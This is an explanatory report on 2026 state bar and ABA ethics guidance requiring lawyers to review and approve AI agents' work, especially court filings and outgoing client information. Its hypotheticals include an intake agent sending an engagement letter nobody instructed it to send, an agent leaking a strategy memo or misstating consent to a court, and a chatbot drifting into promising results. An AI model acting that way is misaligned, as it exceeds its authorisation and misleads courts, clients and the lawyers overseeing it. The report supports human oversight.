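# Human review before AI agents act for lawyers: what state bar ethics guidance requires and why

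## How lawyers are regulated and what an AI agent changes

Lawyers in the United States are personally responsible for the work that leaves their offices, whether a person or a machine produced it. An AI agent (the technology is also called "agentic AI") is an AI system that plans steps, uses tools such as email or a court's filing website, and carries out a task with little or no further prompting. Lawyers now have agents that can do research and draft, send and file documents. During 2026, several state bars published guidance on when a lawyer must review and approve an agent's work before the agent continues. These documents differ in what they require and in how much legal force they have. Understanding them requires some background on who regulates lawyers, which duties are at stake, and what the profession had decided about AI before agents arrived.

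### Who makes the rules

Each state licenses its own lawyers. The state's highest court usually makes the final decisions on admission and discipline, and it relies on a state bar or a separate office to investigate complaints. Some state bars, such as California's, are official bodies that every lawyer in the state must join. Others, such as the New York State Bar Association, are voluntary associations that can advise lawyers but cannot discipline them.

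The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary association too. It writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that binds lawyers only once their state adopts it. Most states have adopted it with changes, so Rule 1.6 is roughly the same across the country, but its wording can differ from state to state.

| Text | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Law, which courts enforce separately from bar discipline |
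| Rule of professional conduct | Usually the state's highest court | Binding; a breach can cost a lawyer a reprimand, a suspension or the license |
| Comment to a rule | Usually the same court | Official help in reading the rule; normally adds no duty of its own |
| Ethics opinion | A bar committee | Usually advisory |
| Practical guidance or guidelines | A state bar, court or association | Advisory |

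A June 17, 2026 order of the Rhode Island Supreme Court shows how much the category matters, because lawyers have to read its two parts differently. In the order, which appears in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for a rules committee meeting, the Rhode Island court amended a comment to its competence rule to say that lawyers should keep up with "existing and developing technology." The court also adopted interim guidelines on generative AI, and wrote that these neither amend the rules nor "carry the force of law."

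Ethics opinions normally apply existing duties. The Alabama State Bar's 2026 formal opinion, *Artificial Intelligence Use*, states explicitly that AI creates no new ethical duties and puts the old ones in a new setting. Ethics opinions are advisory, but Muchman (2024), a law professor and member of the ABA's ethics committee, describes the purpose of ABA opinions as guiding courts, lawyers and the public in applying the Model Rules. Ignoring an opinion does not itself break a rule, but a disciplinary body may interpret the rule the same way the committee did.

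Georgia is an exception to the general pattern because the state bar can ask the Supreme Court to review an advisory opinion, and the court's approval makes the opinion binding, whatever its topic. The State Bar of Georgia's *Formal Advisory Opinion No. 24-1 Issued Pursuant to Bar Rule 4-403* (2026) records one such review. The bar petitioned in September 2025, the court took up the matter in November, and it approved the opinion in August 2026.

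Draft opinions need to be treated separately from final ones. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reported in December that the Florida Bar wanted to keep agents out of depositions and negotiations, but the text was still a proposed advisory opinion at the time. Practical guidance, such as the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers agents, is looser still. NetForLawyers, a site that lists state AI guidance, quotes the bar's description of it as "guiding principles rather than as 'best practices.'"

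Statutes come from outside this system, and courts can be wary of them. When Colorado's legislature considered a 2026 bill on nonlawyers' ownership interests in law firms, members of the Colorado Supreme Court rules committee discussed how the bill might affect the court's authority over the profession.

### The duties at stake

Seven of the Model Rules come up again and again in the texts on agents:

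- Competence (Rule 1.1): a lawyer must bring the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably needs. Comment 8 to the rule adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.
- Diligence (Rule 1.3): a lawyer must act with reasonable diligence and promptness, which includes meeting deadlines.
- Communication (Rule 1.4): a lawyer must reasonably consult the client about the means of reaching the client's goals, and explain enough for the client to make informed decisions.
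- Confidentiality (Rule 1.6): a lawyer must not reveal information about the representation unless the client gives informed consent, the work implicitly calls for it, or an exception applies. The lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure and unauthorized access.
- Candor to the court (Rule 3.3): a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct a material one that the lawyer has already made.
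- Supervision of lawyers (Rule 5.1): managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures in place so that its lawyers follow the rules. Lawyers who directly supervise other lawyers have a similar duty toward them.
- Supervision of nonlawyers (Rule 5.3): the same idea, applied to paralegals, investigators and outside services.

The boundaries between these duties are not fixed. The ABA's ethics committee treats checking AI output mainly as a matter of competence. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, put it under diligence, in a guideline titled "Diligence and Verification of AI-Assisted Work." The choice could matter because an agent can write a competent motion but file it a day late.

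### From "assistants" to "assistance"

The case for finding a duty to supervise software in Rule 5.3 rests partly on a one-word change to its title. In 2012, the ABA changed "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance." The accompanying comments covered technology-enabled services, as Meyers and Adler (2026) point out in *Who supervises the system?*. A companion resolution added technological competence to the comments on Rule 1.1.

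The word "assistance" is broader than "assistant", which means a person, and can include services such as a company that scans documents or a website that stores client files. A lawyer who relies on such a service must make reasonable efforts to ensure that it works in a way compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. On this reading, software that drafts and files motions is also outside help that the lawyer has to supervise.

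That is a fair argument, but the word alone is not enough to support it. A title is not the operative text, and the body of Rule 5.3 still deals with "a nonlawyer" whom the lawyer employs, retains or works with, and with the conduct of "the person." Meyers, who runs a large law firm, and Adler, who runs its AI governance program, write that an agent "has no license to lose or judgment to train." They argue that it fits neither the profession's model of a supervised person nor its model of a bounded tool.

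In a 2026 opinion on using AI agents for client intake, Oregon's bar applied Rule 5.3 to the company that supplies the agent, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). The opinion did not treat the agent itself as an assistant, which avoided the problem of calling software one.

Supervising a vendor mostly means checking its credentials, security and contract terms, while supervising an agent as one would a paralegal means watching what it does on a particular client's matter. A duty to approve a specific email before it goes out is therefore much easier to justify if lawyers must supervise the agent itself than if they must supervise only the vendor. The duties of competence, confidentiality and candor may still require that approval, since they bind the lawyer directly, however the agent is classified.

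### What changes when software acts

Suppose a lawyer needs two more weeks to answer a complaint. With a drafting tool, the lawyer types in the facts and asks for a motion to extend the deadline. The lawyer reads and corrects the tool's draft, asks opposing counsel whether they object, and files the motion.

With an agent, the lawyer might type a single line asking for the extension. Without being given a list of steps, the agent opens the client's file, works out the current deadline from the court's order, and emails opposing counsel to ask for consent. It then reads the reply, drafts a motion stating that the other side agrees, and submits it through the court's filing site.

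The agent might attach an internal strategy memo to the email, which would be a confidentiality problem under Rule 1.6. It might take "let me ask my client" as a yes and say so in the motion, which would put a false statement before the court over the lawyer's name. It might misread the order and file after the deadline. A lawyer using the drafting tool could make the same mistakes, but would see the draft, the address line and the attachment before the email went out, whereas the agent sends it before anyone has read it.

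Sending that email and filing that motion are both external actions, meaning they reach someone outside the firm. The drafting tool cannot send anything, so its drafts go out only through a lawyer. An agent can send and file on its own, so someone has to build in a review checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a lawyer has reviewed and approved the next action. People disagree about how much review is enough at a checkpoint. Meyers and Adler say that the lawyer used to supervise an answer and now has to supervise "a system of delegated decisions."

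What an AI system can do without a lawyer matters more than how the product is labeled. A research tool that searches several databases before it answers also chooses its own steps, but it cannot send anything to opposing counsel. A Colorado Bar Association task force took roughly this view in a report that the association accepted in June 2026. The report, which is among the same Colorado Supreme Court papers, recommended heightened scrutiny for "highly autonomous and high-permission AI systems," so a system's access to files and accounts matters as well as its independence. The task force also observed that solo lawyers without technical training are already building agents to help run their practices. Those lawyers may have no IT department to ask what their agents can access.

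### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's main opinion on AI, Formal Opinion 512, predates this shift. The association's ethics committee published it on July 29, 2024, under the title "Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools." The opinion is about tools that create new content, such as text, images or software code, in response to a user's prompts and questions.

The committee declined to set a single standard for checking a tool's output. Muchman says lawyers need not become experts in these tools but must reasonably understand what a given tool can and cannot do. The amount of independent verification depends on "the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task that it performs." In Muchman's example, document review calls for more checking than generating ideas. Whatever the task, no tool can replace the lawyer's own competent work, and Muchman regards uncritical reliance on its output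 as "almost certainly malpractice."

Some AI tools learn from what users type into them, and can therefore expose one client's information in work for another, even within a single firm. The committee said that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering client information into such a tool, and that a boilerplate waiver is not enough. Managing lawyers must also set clear policies on permitted uses. On supervision, the committee referred to its earlier opinions on outsourcing, which give advice on reference checks, vendors' credentials and conflicts of interest. On candor, it was concerned about the already familiar problem of lawyers filing briefs that cite nonexistent cases.

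Much of this applies to agents. It makes sense to supervise an agent that sorts a lawyer's inbox less closely than one that files motions. Alabama's bar relied on Opinion 512 in 2026 in saying that lawyers remain fully responsible for work done with AI. The Alabama opinion also covers agentic tools, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

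The 2024 opinion is based on a workflow that applies less well to AI agents. In that workflow, a lawyer enters a prompt, receives content, and verifies it before using it. The committee had to decide how carefully the lawyer should check, but it had little reason to decide when, because a draft has no effect until someone uses it. The committee did foresee that it would probably need to update its guidance as the tools developed.

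### The ABA since 2024

As of early December 2026, the ABA appears not to have issued a formal opinion on AI agents. Its closest opinion this year, Opinion 523 in May, lets lawyers restrict their clients' use of AI, partly to protect privilege, according to Olson (2026) in *ABA opinion addresses client rules in engagement letters*. It does not address lawyers' own use of agents. Other opinions this year covered information owed to former clients (*ABA Publishes a new Ethics Opinion*, 2026), lawyers who know of grounds for disqualifying a judge (Stevenson, 2026, *ABA Formal Opinion 522 (2026)*), and, in Opinion 526 of November 18, clients who are about to commit fraud (Hudson, 2026, *Client insists on lying in loan application?*).

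In 2026, the ABA proposed changes to the comments on the Model Rules. The proposals, which were also before the Colorado committee, covered fees, online reviews and prosecutors' disclosures, among other subjects, but none dealt with AI. A new comment to Rule 1.4 would still matter if an agent caused harm, because it says a lawyer should promptly tell a current client about the lawyer's own material error, such as one that causes financial loss or substantial delay. A lawyer who let an agent miss a deadline would have a hard time arguing that the error was the software's and not the lawyer's own.

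In August 2026, a New York City Bar Association committee called for a national AI framework within the ABA's Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. In November, Meyers and Adler wrote that the Model Rules "do not squarely address" agents' autonomy. For now, lawyers have to look to the states for guidance on what to review before an agent acts.

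## What California's 2026 guidance requires before an agent acts

California's guidance on agents began with a letter from the state's Supreme Court on August 22, 2025. The court directed the State Bar to consider moving the principles of its 2023 AI guidance into the official comments on the Rules of Professional Conduct, so that lawyers across the state would know them. It also asked the bar to consider adding comments on newer developments, and gave lawyers' use of "agentic AI" tools as its one example. The court did not suggest how closely lawyers should watch an agent. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) attached the letter to their report to the bar's Board of Trustees, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*.

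That job went to the bar's Standing Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct (COPRAC), which drafts its ethics guidance and rule proposals. *Recommendations from Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct* (Krueger and Doherty, 2023) had already called the first version of the guidance an "interim step" and listed, as a question for further study, how a lawyer can "supervise" non-human assistance that makes its own decisions. After the court's letter, COPRAC reconvened its AI working group, added outside specialists and watched live demonstrations of agents.

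COPRAC then put its detailed treatment of agents into a new edition of the Practical Guidance and separately proposed comments to six rules. The proposed comments refer more generally to "technology, including artificial intelligence." In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens, who works for a legal-services company, criticizes the comments for not addressing agents specifically. The court had asked about comments, but most of what California has on agents is in the Practical Guidance, which has a lower status than comments to the rules.

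The Board approved the new guidance on May 14, 2026, and withdrew the 2023 version. The Board could publish the guidance by its own vote, but the Supreme Court must adopt any changes to the rules or their comments.

### Which systems the guidance covers

COPRAC describes agentic systems as able to pursue goals, choose tools and "execute tasks without immediate human intervention." Its examples are revising pleadings over several rounds, preparing discovery responses, coordinating document review and handling client intake. Intake involves dealing with members of the public, so COPRAC evidently did not mean to limit agents to back-office work.

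The guidance also defines "generative artificial intelligence" to include any current or future system that generates "outputs, recommendations, or actions." Its general provisions on generative AI therefore apply to agents too, whatever the vendor calls the product.

Before using an agent, a lawyer must understand how much autonomy it has, when it may act without a prompt, which data it can reach, and which safeguards would prevent errors and ethical violations. A lawyer who doesn't know that an agent can send email, for example, would struggle to decide where it should stop. Dent (2026) infers in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* that vendors' assurances are not enough. On confidentiality, the guidance explicitly says that reasonable efforts require more than "generalized marketing assurances."

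### Court filings need a lawyer's approval

The guidance is strictest about courts. When a lawyer uses an agent in connection with court filings, no document may go to the court "without lawyer review and approval." This is the clearest review checkpoint in the guidance because it specifies the act, the reviewer and the order of events. It has no exception for routine papers, so even a notice of a changed address needs review and approval.

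The next sentence forbids lawyers to let AI systems "autonomously file documents, communicate with the court, or make representations" for them. The word "autonomously" seems to leave room for an agent to handle mechanical steps such as uploading. If a lawyer reads and approves the final motion, an agent that then uploads it is not really filing on its own. But the court must receive the version the lawyer approved, because if the agent swaps an exhibit after approval, it has filed something no lawyer reviewed.

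The word "autonomously" could apply only to filing, in which case an agent could not communicate with a court even with a lawyer's approval. It would be odd to let an agent upload an approved motion but not send the clerk an approved email about the hearing date.

Before approving a submission, the lawyer must also check AI outputs for accuracy, including the analysis and citations, whether or not a person directed the tool in real time.

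The published guidance does not require the responsible attorney to personally read and verify every citation in a court paper, though some summaries, including Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026), state that it does. SB 574, a 2026 California bill, included a similar requirement. A lawyer who has a colleague check the citations might satisfy the guidance but not a rule that requires personal reading.

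### Legal advice and other acts on a client's behalf

The guidance lets agents do more outside court, provided that a lawyer supervises them. Without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review," a lawyer must not let an agent decide substantive legal questions, give legal advice, draft and file pleadings, or act for a client in some other "representative capacity." COPRAC did not define "representative capacity," but negotiating with opposing counsel would be hard to exclude from it.

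This provision does not mention approval or specify when the review must happen. A lawyer effectively has to review legal advice before the client receives it, because the client may act on bad advice immediately. But a lawyer could plausibly review a legal determination within a longer task, such as which state's law governs a contract, either when the agent reaches it or when the draft is complete.

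This passage sets a looser condition for pleadings than the passage on court filings does. A lawyer should not rely on the looser condition to skip prior approval, since the stricter passage deals specifically with documents going to a court.

The prohibition covers how a lawyer deploys the system, so a lawyer can go against it before anything goes wrong. For example, a firm departs from the guidance as soon as it lets an intake agent tell callers whether they have a valid claim with no lawyer supervising or reviewing the answers, even if every answer turns out to be right.

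### Client information leaving the firm

The confidentiality provision applies to external actions more broadly. A lawyer must not deploy an agent that can send client information externally on its own "without appropriate safeguards and human review." COPRAC's examples are automated communications, filings and data transfers.

The reviewer here is a "human", whereas the provisions on court filings and legal advice call for a lawyer. Read literally, this wording would let a trained paralegal check an agent's email to a court reporter about a deposition. The lawyer would still have to supervise the paralegal and get involved if the email contained legal advice. Mohebbi and Brewer do not explain the difference in wording, which may or may not be deliberate.

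"Client information" probably covers a lot of ordinary correspondence. Under the comments on Rule 1.6 in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), confidentiality extends to information that a lawyer acquires "by virtue of the representation, whatever its source." Even a scheduling email can reveal who the client is or what the dispute is about.

The guidance asks for both human review and technical safeguards, and neither replaces the other. Lawyers must also limit what an agent can access. An agent with standing access to a firm's email and files can leak one client's information into another client's matter, and a reviewer who knows only one of the matters may not notice. Restricting the agent to a single client's folder prevents that mistake without relying on a reviewer to catch it.

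### All other outputs

Most of an agent's work is neither a court filing nor an outgoing message. For that work, the main provision is that lawyers "remain responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings."

The phrase "remain responsible for" could mean that a lawyer must review everything, or that a lawyer who chooses not to will bear the consequences. The first reading is better supported. In a news release about its May meeting, *Board Recommends NextGen Uniform Bar Exam* (2026), the State Bar of California wrote that lawyers "must review and approve AI outputs." The guidance itself treats reviewing, verifying and correcting outputs as part of competence. It also refers to outputs "used in providing legal services", so a lawyer presumably doesn't have to approve drafts that the agent discards.

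Under the guidance, "the greater the level of system autonomy, the greater the lawyer's obligation" to have oversight mechanisms that keep professional judgment with the lawyer. In the confidentiality section, the obligation also depends on the system's level of access. The guidance sets no thresholds, does not rank agents by autonomy, and does not require a checkpoint after every step for any particular kind of agent. It also does not explicitly tie the depth of review to whether an action can be undone, although its general statement that duties depend on the client, the matter and the tool allows for that.

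Competence requires lawyers to reassess a system when they use it for a new kind of legal task, and also periodically, because vendors update their models. A firm that tested an agent on leases in January should not assume that the same checkpoints will be enough for merger agreements in June.

Clients can impose stricter conditions. In 2023 the bar advised that a lawyer "should review" a client's instructions restricting AI, and the 2026 text requires the lawyer to follow them. If a client instructs that a lawyer approve every outgoing email, a lawyer must do so in that client's matters.

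A junior lawyer cannot simply defer to a partner who wants to skip a required review. The guidance tells subordinate lawyers to judge for themselves whether the use of an agent fits their duties. Rule 5.2 gives them some protection by letting them follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question. For example, a subordinate could rely on a supervisor's reasonable decision to let an agent sort documents without review at each step, but not on a decision to let it file a motion that no lawyer has read.

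The request for two more weeks to answer a complaint, described earlier, involves several of these provisions:

| What the agent does | What the guidance requires |
|---|---|
| Opens the client's file | The lawyer limits and monitors its access |
| Works out the deadline from a court order | A lawyer reviews the result, but the guidance does not fix when |
| Emails opposing counsel to ask for consent | Safeguards and human review for client information; a lawyer's supervision and review if the agent is acting for the client |
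| Interprets the reply | No specific checkpoint |
| Drafts the motion | A lawyer reviews it for accuracy before submission |
| Submits the motion | A lawyer has already reviewed and approved it |

If the agent mistakes a noncommittal reply for consent, a lawyer who reads only the motion will see nothing wrong with it. The lawyer has to read the email itself to catch the error.

### The footnote on "technological agents"

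COPRAC's main statement on supervising agents is in a footnote. It uses "supervise" in the ordinary sense there, except when referring to the supervision rules (5.1 to 5.3), and notes that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents." So in California the duty to supervise an agent comes from Rule 1.1, the competence rule, and COPRAC did not have to decide whether software can be a nonlawyer assistant under Rule 5.3.

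California's Rule 5.3 would have been an awkward basis. Its title still uses "Assistants" rather than the ABA's broader "Assistance" (State Bar of California, *Chapter 5. Law Firms and Associations*). Like the ABA's version, the rule refers to a nonlawyer as a "person", and its comment gives secretaries, investigators, law student interns and paraprofessionals as examples.

California has also treated supervision as part of competence before. Until late 2018, the official discussion of its competence rule included a duty to supervise "non-attorney employees or agents", according to the State Bar of California's *Rule 1.1 Competence*. "Agents" there meant people. The 2018 revision moved supervision into separate rules, and a comment to Rule 1.1 now limits that rule to the lawyer's "own professional competence."

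That comment seems at first to conflict with the footnote, because supervising an agent seems to belong under Rule 5.3 if the agent is like an employee. The two texts are compatible if the agent is a tool, since controlling it is then part of doing the lawyer's own work well. The footnote makes most sense on this second view, although the phrase "technological agents" rather suggests the first.

The choice of rule affects when a lawyer risks discipline. Rule 5.3 requires a supervising lawyer to make "reasonable efforts", so a lawyer who fails to make them breaches the rule. A lawyer breaches California's Rule 1.1 only by failing "intentionally, recklessly, with gross negligence, or repeatedly" to perform competently. When the bar kept that standard in 2018, it cited *Lewis v. State Bar* (1981), in which the California Supreme Court reaffirmed that a single act of ordinary negligence does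 not show unfitness to practice.

A lawyer who carelessly approves one bad email from an agent has therefore probably not violated Rule 1.1. Letting the agent send email for months without any review is much more likely to violate the rule, because the failure is repeated and may well be reckless. Other rules, such as those on confidentiality and candor, could still apply to the single email.

### What the guidance leaves open

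COPRAC warns that, because agents can start tasks and use outside tools, a lawyer is more likely to depend on them "without contemporaneous review." It does not define contemporaneous review, which it mentions only once, or directly order lawyers to carry it out. In the next sentence, it requires "meaningful" supervision and review. Elsewhere the guidance calls for training on tools that work "with limited or no real-time human direction", which suggests that COPRAC did not expect a lawyer to watch every step in real time.

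The guidance does not expressly require a lawyer to document the review. It does call for monitoring, verification mechanisms and firm policies, which will often produce records. A firm that checks every outgoing email without recording the checks has not violated any stated requirement, but it would have trouble proving that the checks took place.

The guidance is harder to apply to an agent's internal steps. Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 documents and marks 9,000 of them irrelevant. Read literally, "all outputs, decisions" would require a lawyer to review all 10,000 decisions, which would defeat the purpose of using the agent. If the lawyer reviews only the remaining 1,000 documents, nobody will notice a crucial email among the 9,000. Checking a sample of the rejected documents would be a sensible compromise, but the guidance neither requires it nor states that it is enough.

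Morris (2026), a Los Angeles litigator, raised a version of this problem in August in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*. A proposed comment would require professional judgment over "all aspects" of using technology. Morris argued that, read literally, this could oblige lawyers to reconstruct computations they cannot inspect, but that reviewing only the end product may be too little for a high-risk agent. Morris considered it unsettled what lawyers must review and when they must approve it, and asked COPRAC to turn the Practical Guidance into "an administrable standard."

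It is also unclear whether a lawyer can approve a type of action in advance. A lawyer cannot do this for court filings, because the requirement applies to each document. For other messages, a lawyer might approve a template for confirming appointments and let the agent fill in the dates. The lawyer would have reviewed the wording but not each email, and the guidance does not settle whether that counts as "human review."

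### What force the guidance has in discipline

The State Bar cannot discipline a lawyer merely for departing from the Practical Guidance. Under Rule 1.0 of the State Bar of California's *Rules of Professional Conduct*, lawyers can be disciplined for willfully violating a rule, but the comments are not a basis for discipline. Ethics committees' opinions do not bind lawyers, although lawyers should consult them. The rule does not mention practical guidance, and the nearest equivalent is an ethics opinion. However, COPRAC normally puts its formal opinions out for public comment, and Mohebbi and Brewer mention public comment only for the proposed rule comments.

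A disciplinary case would therefore have to rest on a rule or a statute, and the word "must" in the guidance is binding only where one of these imposes the duty. If an agent files a brief full of invented cases and no lawyer has read it, the rules on competence and candor are obvious possible grounds. But a lawyer whose agent sends a harmless, unchecked email confirming a meeting may have departed from the guidance without breaking any rule.

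The guidance can still matter in such a case. A lawyer can willfully violate a rule without intending to break it, so not having read the guidance is little help. The guidance also makes it harder to argue that the risks of an unsupervised agent were unknown in California after May 2026.

The bar made the guidance sound firmer in 2026 without changing its legal status. COPRAC deleted the 2023 edition's "guiding principles" description, which NetForLawyers quotes, and the new edition instead "outlines the ethical duties required" when lawyers rely on these tools. The State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources* web page still presents the guidance as a way to "assist lawyers" and as a "living document" that the bar will revise.

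The proposed rule comments would have more official standing if the Supreme Court adopted them, but under Rule 1.0 they would help interpret the rules and would not themselves be grounds for discipline. A second round of public comment closed on August 6, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

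## What New York, Florida, Oregon and Washington say

Oregon's bar published advice on agents three months before California did. The advice covers only agents that deal with the public, but it recommends that a lawyer approve everything they do on their own. Florida's bar has drafted a list of tasks that agents should never do. New York's bar has written a guideline specifically for agents. Washington's bar mentions agents but gives no separate advice about them.

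### Oregon's advice on intake agents

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208) covers chatbots that lawyers use for marketing and client intake, such as one on a firm's website that asks visitors about their legal problems. The bar's Board of Governors approved it in February 2026. Lawyers may use these chatbots under certain conditions, and the bar wants closer supervision of those that use AI agents.

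In the bar's example of what could go wrong, a lawyer gives a system the goal of getting a person to become a client. The system creates one agent to gather the person's information, another to draft an engagement letter (the agreement under which a lawyer takes on a client), and a third to enter the information in the firm's client management system. Nobody has instructed any of the agents to send the letter, but one may send it to further the goal, without telling the lawyer.

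The letter could give the firm a client it never meant to accept. In Oregon, whether someone is a lawyer's client depends on what that person reasonably believes, and the bar cites *In re Weidner* (1990) for this test. The firm might then owe competence, diligence and communication to a person no lawyer has spoken to. If that person had a week left to sue and stopped looking for another lawyer, they could lose the claim.

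Because of lawyers' supervisory duties under Rule 5.3, the bar thinks it would be "prudent to subject autonomous learning or actions by a chatbot to lawyer approval." Its examples are drafting and sending an email, letter or text. The advice applies wherever the message goes and whatever it contains, unlike California's provisions on filings and client information. Read literally, it also covers internal steps, such as creating an entry in the client management system.

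The advice is broad but weakly worded. The bar only calls approval prudent, though elsewhere in the opinion it writes that lawyers "must" do certain things, such as confirm that information passing through a chatbot is reasonably secure. A lawyer who lets an intake agent send appointment reminders without approval goes against the bar's advice, but would breach Rule 5.3 only if their overall supervision fell short of reasonable efforts.

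The reference to "learning" is unusual. If visitors sign up more often when a chatbot sounds confident about winning, a chatbot that adapts to past conversations might gradually begin to promise results, and no single message would show the change. The bar does not explain how a lawyer would approve learning, but a lawyer could turn off automatic adaptation or test each new version before visitors can use it.

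The bar accepts review of the conversation itself after the fact. It suggests that the system automatically notify a responsible lawyer, who can promptly check whether the exchange created an attorney-client relationship or other duties, and whether someone needs to tell the visitor that the firm is not taking the case. Trained staff may do this check. The bar also wants the lawyer to review all of the chatbot's communications for false or misleading statements, so that someone can correct errors promptly. It does not explain how this fits with letting staff do the first check.

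Reviewing replies afterwards makes sense because a chatbot that waited for a lawyer before each reply would be little better than a contact form. But it can be hard to tell a reply from an autonomous action. Suppose a visitor asks for the firm's standard agreement and the chatbot emails it. The visitor prompted that email, but the lawyer did not, and it carries the same risk as the engagement letter in the bar's example. A cautious firm would require approval for any message that could commit it to something, whether sent in the chat window or by email.

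Under the opinion, lawyers should also interview each prospective client before forming or proceeding with an attorney-client relationship, which creates a review checkpoint. The bar bases this advice on the solicitation rule, which forbids lawyers to solicit people they know, or should know, are in no state to exercise reasonable judgment about hiring a lawyer. A person might notice that a caller is in shock after an accident when a chatbot would not. An agent that sends engagement letters before the interview defeats the purpose of the advice.

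Oregon's bar comes closest to prohibiting AI from giving legal advice. It says lawyers must be careful that a chatbot does not try to give legal advice, because this could implicate them in the unauthorized practice of law. The bar cites a 2024 joint opinion of the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations, which says a lawyer who lets an AI program give legal advice may be helping its programmer practice law without a license.

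Lawyers have to take reasonable measures against improper statements by the chatbot, and the bar says they can do so only if they can monitor its communications and modify its responses. A firm should therefore avoid a product that hides its conversations with visitors. The firm also has to consider what the chatbot asks, because if a visitor reveals enough about a dispute, the firm may be unable to represent the other side, even if it never takes the visitor as a client. The bar wants lawyers to enter such visitors in their conflict-checking system promptly, but it does not ask for a record that anyone reviewed the conversation.

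### Florida's proposed bans

Florida's draft is stricter about certain tasks. According to Robert, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims, or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, even with a lawyer's approval. Under California's guidance, by contrast, an agent could probably negotiate with opposing counsel if a lawyer meaningfully supervised and reviewed its work.

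Florida's Opinion 24-1 on generative AI had already imposed part of this ban in 2024. It barred lawyers from delegating the negotiation of claims, or any other function that needs a lawyer's "personal judgment and participation", according to an article on JD Supra. The word "participation" suggests why approval isn't enough. A lawyer who approves a list of deposition questions has exercised judgment but has not taken part in the deposition, where much of the skill lies in following up on the answers.

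Under the ban, an agent could presumably still summarize the medical records before a settlement negotiation or draft an outline for the deposition. Transmitting an offer is a harder case. If a lawyer decides to offer $40,000 and tells an agent to email that figure, the agent is acting more like a messenger than a negotiator. If the lawyer sets a ceiling of $60,000 and leaves the agent to bargain, the agent is choosing each offer and concession, which the draft would forbid. The category of work that calls for a lawyer's "own judgment" is harder to apply, since much legal work involves some judgment.

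The draft's main example is a much more ordinary task, managing a lawyer's calendar. Given broad access, an agentic system could assign agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify the proposed attendees and develop agendas. The draft warns that "each of these tasks presents its own risks", and that lawyers who fail to understand them can quickly break legal or ethical rules.

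The lawyer's single instruction in this example sets off four activities, each of which may need a different safeguard, though the lawyer might think of the job as clerical and never consider a checkpoint. Reading the email gives the system access to privileged messages from many clients. Recording a meeting may require the participants' consent, and it produces a transcript that someone has to keep secure. Sending a notice to attendees is an external action, and if the agent attaches an agenda that lists the client's weak points, it reveals the client's strategy to everyone invited.

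The draft also advises lawyers to tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. Lawyers should warn clients that prompts, files and chat histories the clients create with an outside AI provider may not be privileged. For example, a client who pastes a lawyer's letter into a public chatbot and asks whether the advice is good may be creating a document that the other side can obtain.

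Telling clients that an agent is answering does not replace review. Clients who know this can ask for a person or be more careful about what they reveal, but they usually cannot tell whether the answer is legally correct.

None of this is final. Robert reported on December 3 that the Florida Bar's Board Review Committee on Professional Ethics would vote the following week, and that the board of governors would likely hold a final vote in the spring of 2027. The same committee invited members to comment on the earlier opinion before the board considered it in January 2024, according to the notice, The Florida Bar's *Proposed Advisory Opinion 24-1 Regarding Lawyers’ use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. If the bar does so again, the wording could still change. Robert does not mention any requirement to record a lawyer's review or identify the rule the bans are based on.

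### Washington's general duties

The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (Advisory Opinion 202505, 2025) mentions agentic AI only in its definition of artificial intelligence, which distinguishes agentic AI that functions "as an agent for the user" from future "autonomous AI" that may work with a substantial degree of independence. The drafting committee avoided narrow definitions and specific products because the technology was changing quickly. The opinion therefore applies to agents, but lawyers have to work out from their general duties where an agent should stop.

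The committee's firmest statement is that lawyers may never delegate professional judgment, or responsibility for their work, to an AI tool. Letting an agent file a motion that no lawyer has read would be hard to reconcile with that, or with the committee's insistence that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of their court filings. The opinion offers less guidance on an agent that emails opposing counsel about a date, which takes little judgment.

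The opinion illustrates each duty with a fictional lawyer, and in the examples about court filings, a person always files. One of them is still relevant to agents because it shows that approval alone is not enough. Anne, a senior partner, gives her whole firm an AI research tool with only a brief email to introduce it. She assigns a divorce case to Gabe, who uses the tool to write a motion and does not check it thoroughly. Anne, busy with a trial, glances at the motion and files it. The judge finds that several key cases are misquoted, and it turns out the tool invented them.

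A lawyer looked at this motion and approved it before it went to court, but the committee still found fault with Anne's review, the poor training and the lack of a clear policy. It concluded that she had delegated her professional judgment to the tool by trusting it without question. By that reasoning, a lawyer who clicks "approve" on an agent's filing after a few seconds is in much the same position.

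The committee's discussion of confidentiality could matter even more for agents. It cites *In re Cross*, a 2021 Washington case, for the principle that a lawyer can violate the confidentiality rule without meaning to reveal anything, if the lawyer intended the act that revealed the information. The committee applies this principle to smart speakers. A lawyer who uses one with its listening function on may violate the rule, because the vendor might overhear a client.

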